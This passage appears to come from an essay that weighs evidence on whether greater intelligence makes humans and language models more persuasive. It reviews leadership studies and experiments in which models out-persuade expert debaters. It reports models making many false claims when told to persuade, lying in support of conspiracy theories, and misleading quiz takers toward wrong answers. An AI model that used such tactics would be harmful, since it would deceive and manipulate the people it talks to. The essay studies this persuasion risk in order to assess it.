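In the first, people accept a leader who is better at solving problems than they are. A leader of average intelligence is brighter than 50 per cent of the group, one who is one standard deviation above average is brighter than 84 per cent, and one who is two above is brighter than 98 per cent. Extra intelligence therefore always makes a leader acceptable to more people, but each increase adds fewer than the last.

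In the second model, people must also be able to understand the leader. Simonton assumes this requires a gap in intelligence of no more than about one standard deviation, so the leader influences only people who are less intelligent than he is by up to that amount. The third model adds rivals, who are more intelligent than the leader and can find fault with him. It subtracts their share of the group from the share who follow him. The table shows the results for a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

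| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent than the leader | Of the whole group, less intelligent but able to follow him | More intelligent than the leader | Followers minus rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 107 | 68% | 38% | 32% | 6 |
| 118 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 135 | 99% | 8% | 1% | 7 |
| 145 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

Influence peaks at an IQ of about 118, or 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost no rivals, but hardly anyone understands him. The fourth model applies the same reasoning to groups with different averages, so the best leader for a group of physicists would be brighter than the best leader for a street gang.

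Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from large private companies. Only 171 of them had intelligence scores, which came from a twelve-minute test. On average, nearly eight people rated each manager's leadership. Most were subordinates, and the rest were colleagues and bosses. They rated, for example, whether the manager inspired people, had a good strategy and helped others reach their goals.

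The theory predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124. They peaked at about 120, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More intelligent managers got clearly better ratings up to the peak, and the fitted curve turned down above it.

This is the best evidence for the "rise, then fall" curve in people, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers didn't test the intelligence of the managers' subordinates. They assumed an average of about 106, based on typical scores for office workers, so the study can't show that the curve depends on the gap in intelligence between leader and followers.

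The downward part of the curve is also based on few people. If the scores followed a bell curve, just under forty managers were above the peak and only about ten had an IQ above 130. The researchers fitted a parabola, which can't rise and then stay flat, so it might have shown a decline even if ratings had only levelled off at 120.

The way companies choose managers could also produce a decline. Suppose a company promotes people who are either very clever or very good with others. Its managers of average intelligence would all have strong social skills, but some of its cleverest managers would have poor ones. Among managers, higher intelligence would then go with worse social skills, even if the two were unrelated among people in general. Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for personality, which should remove some of this effect but probably not all.

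Evidence from other parts of life suggests that high intelligence carries no general penalty. Brown and colleagues (2021) compared people's cognitive ability in youth with their later education, work, health and social lives, and found no point beyond which higher scores stopped helping or started to hurt. They didn't study persuasion, though, and a very intelligent person could do well in life without being persuasive.

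Antonakis and colleagues don't claim that very intelligent leaders do their jobs badly. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in a strategic role, where people judge a leader mainly by results. American presidents may show the difference between doing a job well and winning people over. Historians rate presidents with higher estimated intelligence more highly, with a correlation of 0.55, yet the brightest presidents have tended to win their elections by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". But there have been only a few dozen presidents, their intelligence had to be estimated, and a narrow margin can have many causes besides how a candidate speaks.

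The theory depends most on the assumption that a very intelligent leader doesn't simplify what he says. Simonton assumes this because simple language may sound condescending to some of the group and unsophisticated to the rest. That is plausible for a manager who has to address everyone at once, but a doctor can explain an illness separately to a child and to a colleague, in language that suits each. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could simplify successfully, comprehension would no longer matter and the first model would apply. More intelligence would then always help a little, contrary to a strict reading of step (4).

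### The genius and the cat

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gives an example similar to Barak and Edelman's dog with its bone. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking studied cats for the rest of his life, he couldn't talk the cat into the carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski adds that Einstein could pick the cat up, but he would be using his muscles rather than his intelligence.

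The usual reply, as with the dog, is that people manage animals far better than animals manage one another. A shepherd with a trained dog can move three hundred sheep through a gate, which no sheep could do. An owner can also get a cat into a carrier without force, which no other cat could do, by leaving the carrier open in the living room for a few weeks and feeding the cat inside it until the cat walks in by itself.

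This is closer to persuasion than a bribe is, because the owner has given the cat evidence it can understand, which changes what the cat expects to happen in the carrier. It still isn't strictly persuasion, because the owner hasn't told the cat anything.

The reply is weaker evidence that individual genius helps. People learned to train animals over many generations, and a veterinary nurse of average intelligence would probably get the cat into the carrier sooner than Hawking because she has the expertise. Still, somebody had to be intelligent enough to work out the method.

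Cegłowski's example also leaves out language. The cat can't follow even the simplest argument, so Hawking's ability to produce a better one is useless. People can follow simple arguments from someone far more intelligent than they are, just as a ten-year-old can follow a good teacher. The example shows that intelligence can't make up for the lack of a common language, but it gives little evidence about how much intelligence helps someone persuade people who share their language.

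### The narrow range of human intelligence

Most studies of human persuaders compare people of fairly similar intelligence, which makes any effect of intelligence look smaller, a problem statisticians call *range restriction*. For example, height is a great advantage in basketball, but among professionals it is a much weaker predictor of how good a player is, because nearly all of them are tall.

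Suppose intelligence and persuasive power correlate at 0.30 in the whole population. In a group whose intelligence scores vary only half as much, the correlation would be about 0.16, even if each IQ point helped just as much. Salespeople and managers are groups of this kind because employers don't hire at random. Correcting for this effect, called range restriction, raised Judge and colleagues' correlation between intelligence and leadership from 0.21 to 0.27.

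The correction works only within the human range. An IQ score measures how someone compares with other people and has no natural zero, so nobody can extend the trend line to work out how much more persuasive a mind far outside that range would be.

The tasks may also limit the results. Someone who has to persuade a stranger about gun control in one paragraph can't ask questions, find out what worries the reader or come back the next day with better evidence. The most intelligent writers in the sample may have had ideas that the task didn't let them use.

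Mental ability varies more among children than among adults. In 2013, Virginia Slaughter and colleagues asked young children to persuade a puppet to eat raw broccoli or brush its teeth. Those who were better at understanding what other people think and want also argued more effectively. The puppet couldn't change its mind, so the researchers were measuring the arguments and not their effect. Older children also know more and have had more practice at getting their way. Still, few people would expect a three-year-old to argue as well as an adult, and some of the difference is surely due to mental ability. Persuasive power therefore probably rises with intelligence over part of the range, even if the rise is hard to detect among adults.

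## Whether larger and more capable language models persuade better

Researchers can test step (4) more cleanly with language models than with people. They can give a weak model and a strong one the same instructions and issue, and assign listeners to them at random. A commanding voice or a rich sales territory can't confound the comparison, because models have neither. Models also differ enormously in ability, and the weakest can barely stay on topic, so range restriction is much less of a problem than it is with managers or salespeople.

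Most of this research compares models by size. A model first learns to predict text, a stage called *pre-training*. In *post-training*, the developer then teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and behave in particular ways. Size is usually measured by pre-training *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in the first stage.

### Single messages

The first large test gave little support to the idea that persuasive power grows with intelligence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the returns diminished so sharply that the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

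The larger models seemed to persuade better because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Extra size helps a model a lot until it can do both, and adds little after that, which closely resembles the "ceiling" curve. But a single message gives a persuader little room to show skill, since the writer never hears the reader's objections.

### Conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), the same group, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. They believe it is the largest study of persuasion by machines so far. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two turns without losing any pay,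 but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 3.6 points more than that. An earlier study by Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, but it had far fewer participants. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

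In language models, persuasive power rises reliably with size when other things are equal. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. Those models had very different post-training, so the researchers also post-trained a set of freely available models in the same way. Among these, the increase was 1.83 points. The largest took about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which at that rate amounts to almost 7 points.

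The models that companies sell usually differ in more than compute. Among models post-trained by their developers, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain in persuasion of only 0.32 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The compute figures are estimates from outside the companies.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
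| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, slightly more than the gap in the table. Based on the overall trend, a model would need about 160 times the compute to gain that much from size alone.

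The 0.32 figure is very uncertain. The true change per tenfold increase could be anything from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 1.9. Size may therefore still help these models, and differences in post-training may be hiding most of the benefit. However, a direct comparison suggests that size helps them less than it helps the others.

### What ten more points would cost

The most advanced models in the study had an average effect of 10.6 points. Suppose somebody wanted to add ten more by size alone. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, the model would need 10 ÷ 1.59 = 6.29 such increases, and

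10^6.29 ≈ 2 million

times the compute. A developer who managed a tenfold increase every two years would need more than twelve years. A hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points.

Small errors in the slope greatly change this answer. At the top of the researchers' range (2.13 points per tenfold increase), ten more points would take about 50,000 times the compute, and at the bottom (1.07 points) about two billion times. The slope may also be too steep for large models. If the smallest models persuaded badly because they lost track of the conversation, part of the rise comes from overcoming a problem that large models no longer have.

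If size were the only way to make a machine more persuasive, step (6) would be roughly true of any machine that developers are likely to build soon. But whether the returns diminish depends on what we measure persuasion against. They diminish severely relative to compute, because each extra 1.59 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. But each tenfold increase in compute may also raise capability by only a fixed amount. In that case, persuasive power rises steadily with capability, and each further gain in capability takes more compute than the last.

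### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without making them larger. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no reliable difference (0.26 points).

Their second method used a *reward model*, a program that scores another program's output. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points to the freely available models' starting effect of 7.3. A campaign uses the same strategy when it makes many advertisements and runs the one that tests best with voters. The reward model predicts the best option without such a test, which political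 professionals were hardly able to do.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that selection raised the persuasive effect of one small model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), from about 6 points to about 9. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about fifty times as much compute. But the reward model that selected the small model's responses was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that a small model can persuade as well without help from a much larger one.

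The developers' own models gained much less from selection, about 0.6 points on a starting effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference.

Personalisation had even less effect, adding an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version of it added more than one point. In some conversations the model knew the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. In others the researchers had also used facts such as age, gender and party in training. Argyle and colleagues had also found that personalisation added little. But Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison may understate the value of knowing a listener's objections, because participants could raise them during the conversation even when the model had not seen them beforehand.

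### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also varied the model's instructions. One version simply told it to be as persuasive as possible, and seven others told it to use a particular strategy. The most effective was the "information prompt", which told the model to give facts and evidence and raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two popular techniques did worse than the simple instruction: appeals to the listener's moral values, and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them.

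Models given the information prompt had a higher *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims with this prompt, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the combinations of model, instructions and training that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and 75 per cent among the developers' own models.

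This suggests one way capability could help a persuader, since a model that knows more can produce more relevant facts without pausing. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that makes more claims may also answer more of the listener's objections, and those answers could be what persuades the listener.

Many of the extra claims were false. An automated fact-check rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent with the information prompt and 78 per cent without it. The newer version was much more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Selection by the reward model also lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the freely available models.

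The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models arguing for conspiracy theories were more persuasive when they were allowed to lie, but most political positions probably have more true arguments in their favor than conspiracy theories do.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the best combination of model, instructions, personalisation and training. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The average was more than 5 points above that of the typical advanced model, a gain that would take about 2,000 times the compute if it came from the size trend alone. So the models could be made considerably more persuasive than they ordinarily were, at least in a paid survey. The researchers point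 out that people outside a survey may not be willing to sit through a long, fact-filled political conversation with a machine. About 30 per cent of the claims made under the best combination were inaccurate.

### Why size is a poor stand-in for capability

Pre-training compute is only a partial measure of a model's ability, because it leaves out everything the developer does after pre-training. The two versions of GPT-4o count as equal on this measure, even if one is much better than the other at mathematics, writing or understanding what a user wants.

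Sceptics can take the 3.50-point gap between the two versions as evidence that persuasiveness depends on training tricks and not on intelligence. Believers can reply that post-training made the newer version more capable and therefore more persuasive. To decide between these readings, the researchers would have had to plot persuasive effect against scores on general tests of ability, but they plotted it against compute. The newer version's lower accuracy counts somewhat against the believers, since we would expect a more capable model to get more facts right. Among the freely available models, where only size varied, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

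### Newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ask whether recent gains in capability have made models more persuasive. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the accuracy of leading models rose from 54 to 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 1 to 41 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems.

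Two experiments, with 19,145 participants in all, tested seven models from four companies. The issues were whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. In August 2025 the models argued for the lower fees and against the higher minimum wage. In November they argued against whatever position the participant had stated beforehand.

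In each cell of the table, the first number is the effect on immigration and the second is the effect on the minimum wage, in percentage points.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 22.4; 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19.3; 16.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 19.0; 11.7 | GPT-5: 15.8; 14.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 20.9; 14.1 | Gemini 3: 15.2; 13.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 18.8; 12.7 | Grok 4: 12.0; 10.7 |

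An effect of 16.7 means roughly that the share of people taking the model's side was 16.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a 100-point scale, so we can't compare the two sets of figures directly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. Their main evidence is that all the models they tested in August were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas a chatbot based on the older Claude 3.5 had done no better than advertisements in an earlier study in a similar setting. This is weak evidence about causes because neither of their experiments included an older model, so something else about the earlier study might explain the difference.

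Grok 4 was in both experiments, so we can use it to roughly compare the older and newer models. In August, the other three companies' models were on average 1.6 points more persuasive than Grok 4. In November, their successors were on average 4.5 points more persuasive, and each company's models had improved relative to Grok 4 on both issues. We would expect this if the newer models were better persuaders. But the comparison depends on Grok 4's results, which may have been unusually poor in November, and the models in the two experiments were arguing with different people for partly different conclusions.

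Among models of the same generation, test scores predicted persuasive power poorly. When Grok 4 came out, xAI reported that it had scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. That was about double the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive model in these experiments. This may be another case of range restriction, since all four companies' models were near the top of the range of capability. Still, it shows that a company's post-training can easily matter more than a modest lead in capability.

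The newest of these models came out in November 2025, so the experiments can't show how persuasive later ones are.

### A disagreement about facts

Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt, and overall it did not help. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar but smaller drop, so the GPT-5 result is unlikely to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each did about 3 points better with the prompt, but those gains could easily be chance.

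A language model rated each of 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how far people changed their minds. The strongest association was with urging the listener to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a state representative. Challenging the listener's position was associated with less persuasion.

Reverse causation may explain these associations. A model will probably suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind, and keep arguing with someone who isn't. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the associations as causal. The results for the information prompt are harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned it at random.

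The number of issues might explain part of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues, and facts about the unfamiliar ones can tell people something new. Chen and colleagues used two, including the minimum wage, which Americans have been arguing about for decades. Newer models may also supply enough facts without being told to, so that asking them for more makes their messages tedious. Neither study tested these explanations.

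Chen and colleagues raise a further doubt about experiments that forbid a model to use facts. The rule may make the model worse at conversation in general, which would reduce its persuasive power for reasons unrelated to evidence. This doubt also applies to *Just the Facts*, where a model barred from using evidence or reasoning lost about two-thirds of its effect on conspiracy belief. It doesn't apply to the experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues added facts and persuasion rose.

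### Models that persuade other models

Some researchers save money by using a language model as the listener too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), seven models argued with a small Llama model, which gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. Over three rounds, the strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved that opinion by 1.27 points. GPT-4o moved it by 0.62, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters moved it by between 0.23 and 0.42. If people responded the same way, this would be strong evidence that more capable models persuade better.

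But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model being persuaded. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama model by 0.23 points and another small model, Mistral, by 1.48. Even a persuader with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.34 points over three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review some of the conversations, but only to judge whether the model being persuaded had responded reasonably. They also cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness agreed poorly with people's.

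Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, used models as listeners to save time and resources, though he acknowledges that human listeners would be ideal. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people in online debates who had said whether a reply changed their view. Both responded to the strongest persuasive cues, but people gave more weight to new content, assertive language and emotional appeals, while models gave more weight to formatting and signs of credibility. A persuader might therefore do well against a listening model partly by formatting its messages neatly.

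## Skilled humans and language models on the same task

Step (6) depends partly on whether the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. Giving skilled humans and capable models the same task and the same kind of listener is a better test of this than studies that compare only people or only models, which can't show where the limit is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

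### The contest

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

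The AI persuaders were six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the group's earlier study of 707 issues.

The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The random laypeople were 132 British survey takers with no special skill.
- The tournament winners were 87 of the best persuaders from a four-round knockout contest, in which 1,154 survey takers held 9,475 conversations.
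- The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions.
- The canvassers were 19 professionals from a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held at least 10,000 or so conversations in their careers.

The researchers tried hard to give the skilled groups a fair chance. The top four persuaders in each group won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote, had three weeks' notice, and earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. They and the tournament winners also earned a per-conversation bonus that grew with their persuasive effect relative to the AI's.

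| Persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI was clearly more persuasive than every group of humans. Its estimated effect was 12.9 points across all three experiments and 13.9 points in the first two. Of the people who had opposed the statement beforehand, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

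The AI's effect was about a third larger than that of the coached debaters. At least for typed conversations between strangers, these results are evidence against some sceptics' view that natural selection has already brought humans close to the limit of persuasion. But an advantage of that size is far from an ability to persuade any person of any claim.

The coaching used the AI that had beaten the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them chatted with it, saw its instructions, and reviewed their old conversations, which were marked to show how far each listener's view had moved. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more factual claims. In a direct before-and-after comparison, their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

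In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on methods that may suit humans better, such as telling stories or drawing the listener out. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### How little individual humans differed

The averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments. The 43 coached debaters had two estimates each, one before coaching and one after, making 318 estimates for 275 people. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's.

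Each person held only about eight to twenty-five conversations, so luck explains much of the difference between their raw results. The researchers allowed for this by pulling each estimate towards the average for the person's group, which also makes very high estimates rare. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If all the humans had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by luck alone.

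Once the researchers had allowed for luck, humans in the same group hardly differed in how persuasive they were. The standard deviation between persuaders, pooled across the groups, was 0.7 points. If intelligence and persuasive power correlated at 0.3 within such a group, an extra 15 IQ points would be associated with only 0.2 points more persuasion. Even with a perfect correlation, the difference would be only 0.7 points. This may be one reason researchers have struggled to identify the traits of good persuaders.

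Other results suggest that people in general vary more than this. If the standard deviation among ordinary people were 0.7, a tournament that picked out the best tenth perfectly would select people about 1.2 points more persuasive than average. The winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random laypeople. Three hours of practice and better pay may have helped them, but the true standard deviation may also be larger than 0.7.

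The spread was probably wider among the winners. The researchers put the chance that another persuader from that group would beat the AI at 0.09 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If so, roughly one in 1,100 such persuaders could match the AI, and a large country would have some of them, a possibility that a sample of 275 people can't rule out.

Debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so people do differ in something that affects how persuasive they are. Debaters are probably more intelligent than average, but neither group took an intelligence test, and the debaters also had practice, preparation, higher pay and their choice of issues.

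### Slowing the machine down

Before their coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, averaging 54 words. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote only about 55 words.

The slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a measured difference of 0.0 points (the true difference could be about 1.7 points either way). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, although participants talked to both AIs for about the same number of turns.

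The researchers think the unrestricted AI won because it could fit in more information. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. Participants rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

Claim density also predicted persuasive effect across the 13 combinations of persuader and experiment in the first two studies. Differences in the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect (*R²* = 0.89). The figure was the same among the human groups alone. When the researchers compared AI and human conversations with the same number of claims, the AI no longer had a detectable advantage.

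The *R²* of 0.89 describes 13 averages, which leave out most of the variation between individual listeners, so the result of one conversation would be much harder to predict. As in the group's earlier study, the researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. They did find that persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

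The number of claims alone doesn't explain the result well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12, and its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, yet it only tied with them on persuasion.

Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better or connected them more closely to what the listener had just said. Or the AI may write badly when it has to make its case in 55 words. Claim density explains much of the unrestricted AI's lead, but claims from different persuaders may not be equally persuasive.

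Many claims may persuade better than a few because each claim adds a little, or because a long list is more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation is right.

If people are responding to the length of the list, the quality of the reasoning may matter less than it seems to. The accuracy results give this some support. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number (an *R²* of 0.75), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

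So listeners wanted facts but, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories, couldn't tell which ones were true.

### Whether speed and recall count as intelligence

The AI won because it could produce a lot of relevant information quickly. This supports the view that intelligence makes people more persuasive only if speed and recall are part of intelligence.

There are good reasons to count speed and knowledge as parts of intelligence. Many intelligence tests have time limits, and the widely used Wechsler tests include both speed tasks and general-knowledge questions. Bostrom counts a mind that works like a human one, only much faster, as one kind of superintelligence. A debater who could think of the perfect statistic in one second would also seem cleverer than one who thought of it after the debate.

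The AI's recall also involved choosing relevant facts. An encyclopaedia holds more facts than any debater, but it can't identify which ones answer the worry a listener has just typed. To do that, a persuader has to understand the worry, find the facts that bear on it and explain them clearly. We would call this intelligent if a person did it slowly, and a model that does it in under a second is doing the same thing faster.

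However, typing faster doesn't make a person more intelligent, and the rules of the experiment made typing speed especially important. Debaters couldn't copy and paste, so they couldn't use paragraphs they had written in advance, and they couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. Under different rules, they might have been more persuasive without being any more intelligent.

Speaking would also have helped the human debaters. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a debater could say almost 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, which is close to the AI's 294. Much of the AI's lead may therefore come from making humans type. In a spoken debate, the speed at which listeners can follow speech would limit both the AI and the humans.

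Recall is also a doubtful case, because it depends on knowledge as well as intelligence. A model has read far more about British policy than a debater could read in eight hours. If its advantage is mainly that it knows more, it resembles an expert who beats a clever amateur, and it is uncontroversial that expertise can help.

The slowed-down AI roughly separates the effects of speed and length from those of knowledge and reasoning. It kept all its knowledge and whatever reasoning ability it had, but its replies were slower and shorter, and it did no better than very good human debaters. That counts against the idea that it also argued better, sentence for sentence. It was still about 5 points more persuasive than the random laypeople, and speed can't explain that difference because its replies were as slow as a debater's.

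The answer matters more for step (4) than for step (6). Someone who thinks intelligence is the quality of a person's reasoning can accept all of the experiment's results and still believe intelligence adds little to persuasion. But step (6) is about how persuasive a far more intelligent machine would be, and such a machine would presumably also be fast and well informed.

### Asking for money

People may change a number on a survey more readily than they give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

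Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all fourteen questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The questions covered methods as different as stirring participants' emotions and helping them plan what to do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything, so the ratings don't show which method worked.

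This result makes it harder to argue that the AI changes only what people say in surveys. But giving away part of an unexpected pound costs very little, and canvassers who usually work face to face are at a considerable disadvantage when they have to type. The AI may not have the same threefold advantage when the request is for a monthly direct debit or when the canvasser is on a doorstep.

### Five to ten months later

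In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements, most of them about ten months after the conversation.

| Persuaders | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Most of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared. The remaining effect was small but probably real, likely between 0.4 and 3.3 points. The humans' remaining effect was too small to detect. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', but the human figure is so uncertain that the humans' share may have been larger. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

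More of the effect lasted in earlier experiments, especially with conspiracy theories, but those researchers followed people for only a month or two. Changes in policy opinions may also fade faster because people keep hearing about the issue from the news and friends, whereas someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seems to ripple may never hear the hoax claim again.

A lead of 1.5 points after several months would rarely matter to an individual, but it could matter in a close election if enough voters were willing to chat with a campaign's language model. Nobody has tested whether the effects would add up if people talked to the same model every week, or whether people would get used to it.

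The listeners were also paid volunteers, who often took part more than once. The AI's lead held up in their first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but people who would never join such a study may react differently. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results don't show whether an AI could be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor, who starts with the listener's trust. Experienced salespeople and politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers.

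### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human and model persuaders on questions with correct answers. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

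Quiz takers gave the answer Claude wanted 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a human wanted 59.9 per cent of the time. These figures overstate persuasion, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. A comparison with people who took the quiz alone, and got 70.2 per cent right, gives a better idea of the effect:

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
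|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was better than humans at helping people and much better at misleading them. When it argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as when a human did.

The researchers then compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the humans from the first experiment, on the types of question used in both experiments. Overall, DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than the humans. It did better only when arguing for the wrong answer. In those cases, 34.7 per cent of quiz takers followed DeepSeek, while 28.2 per cent followed humans. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Claude, because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a human.

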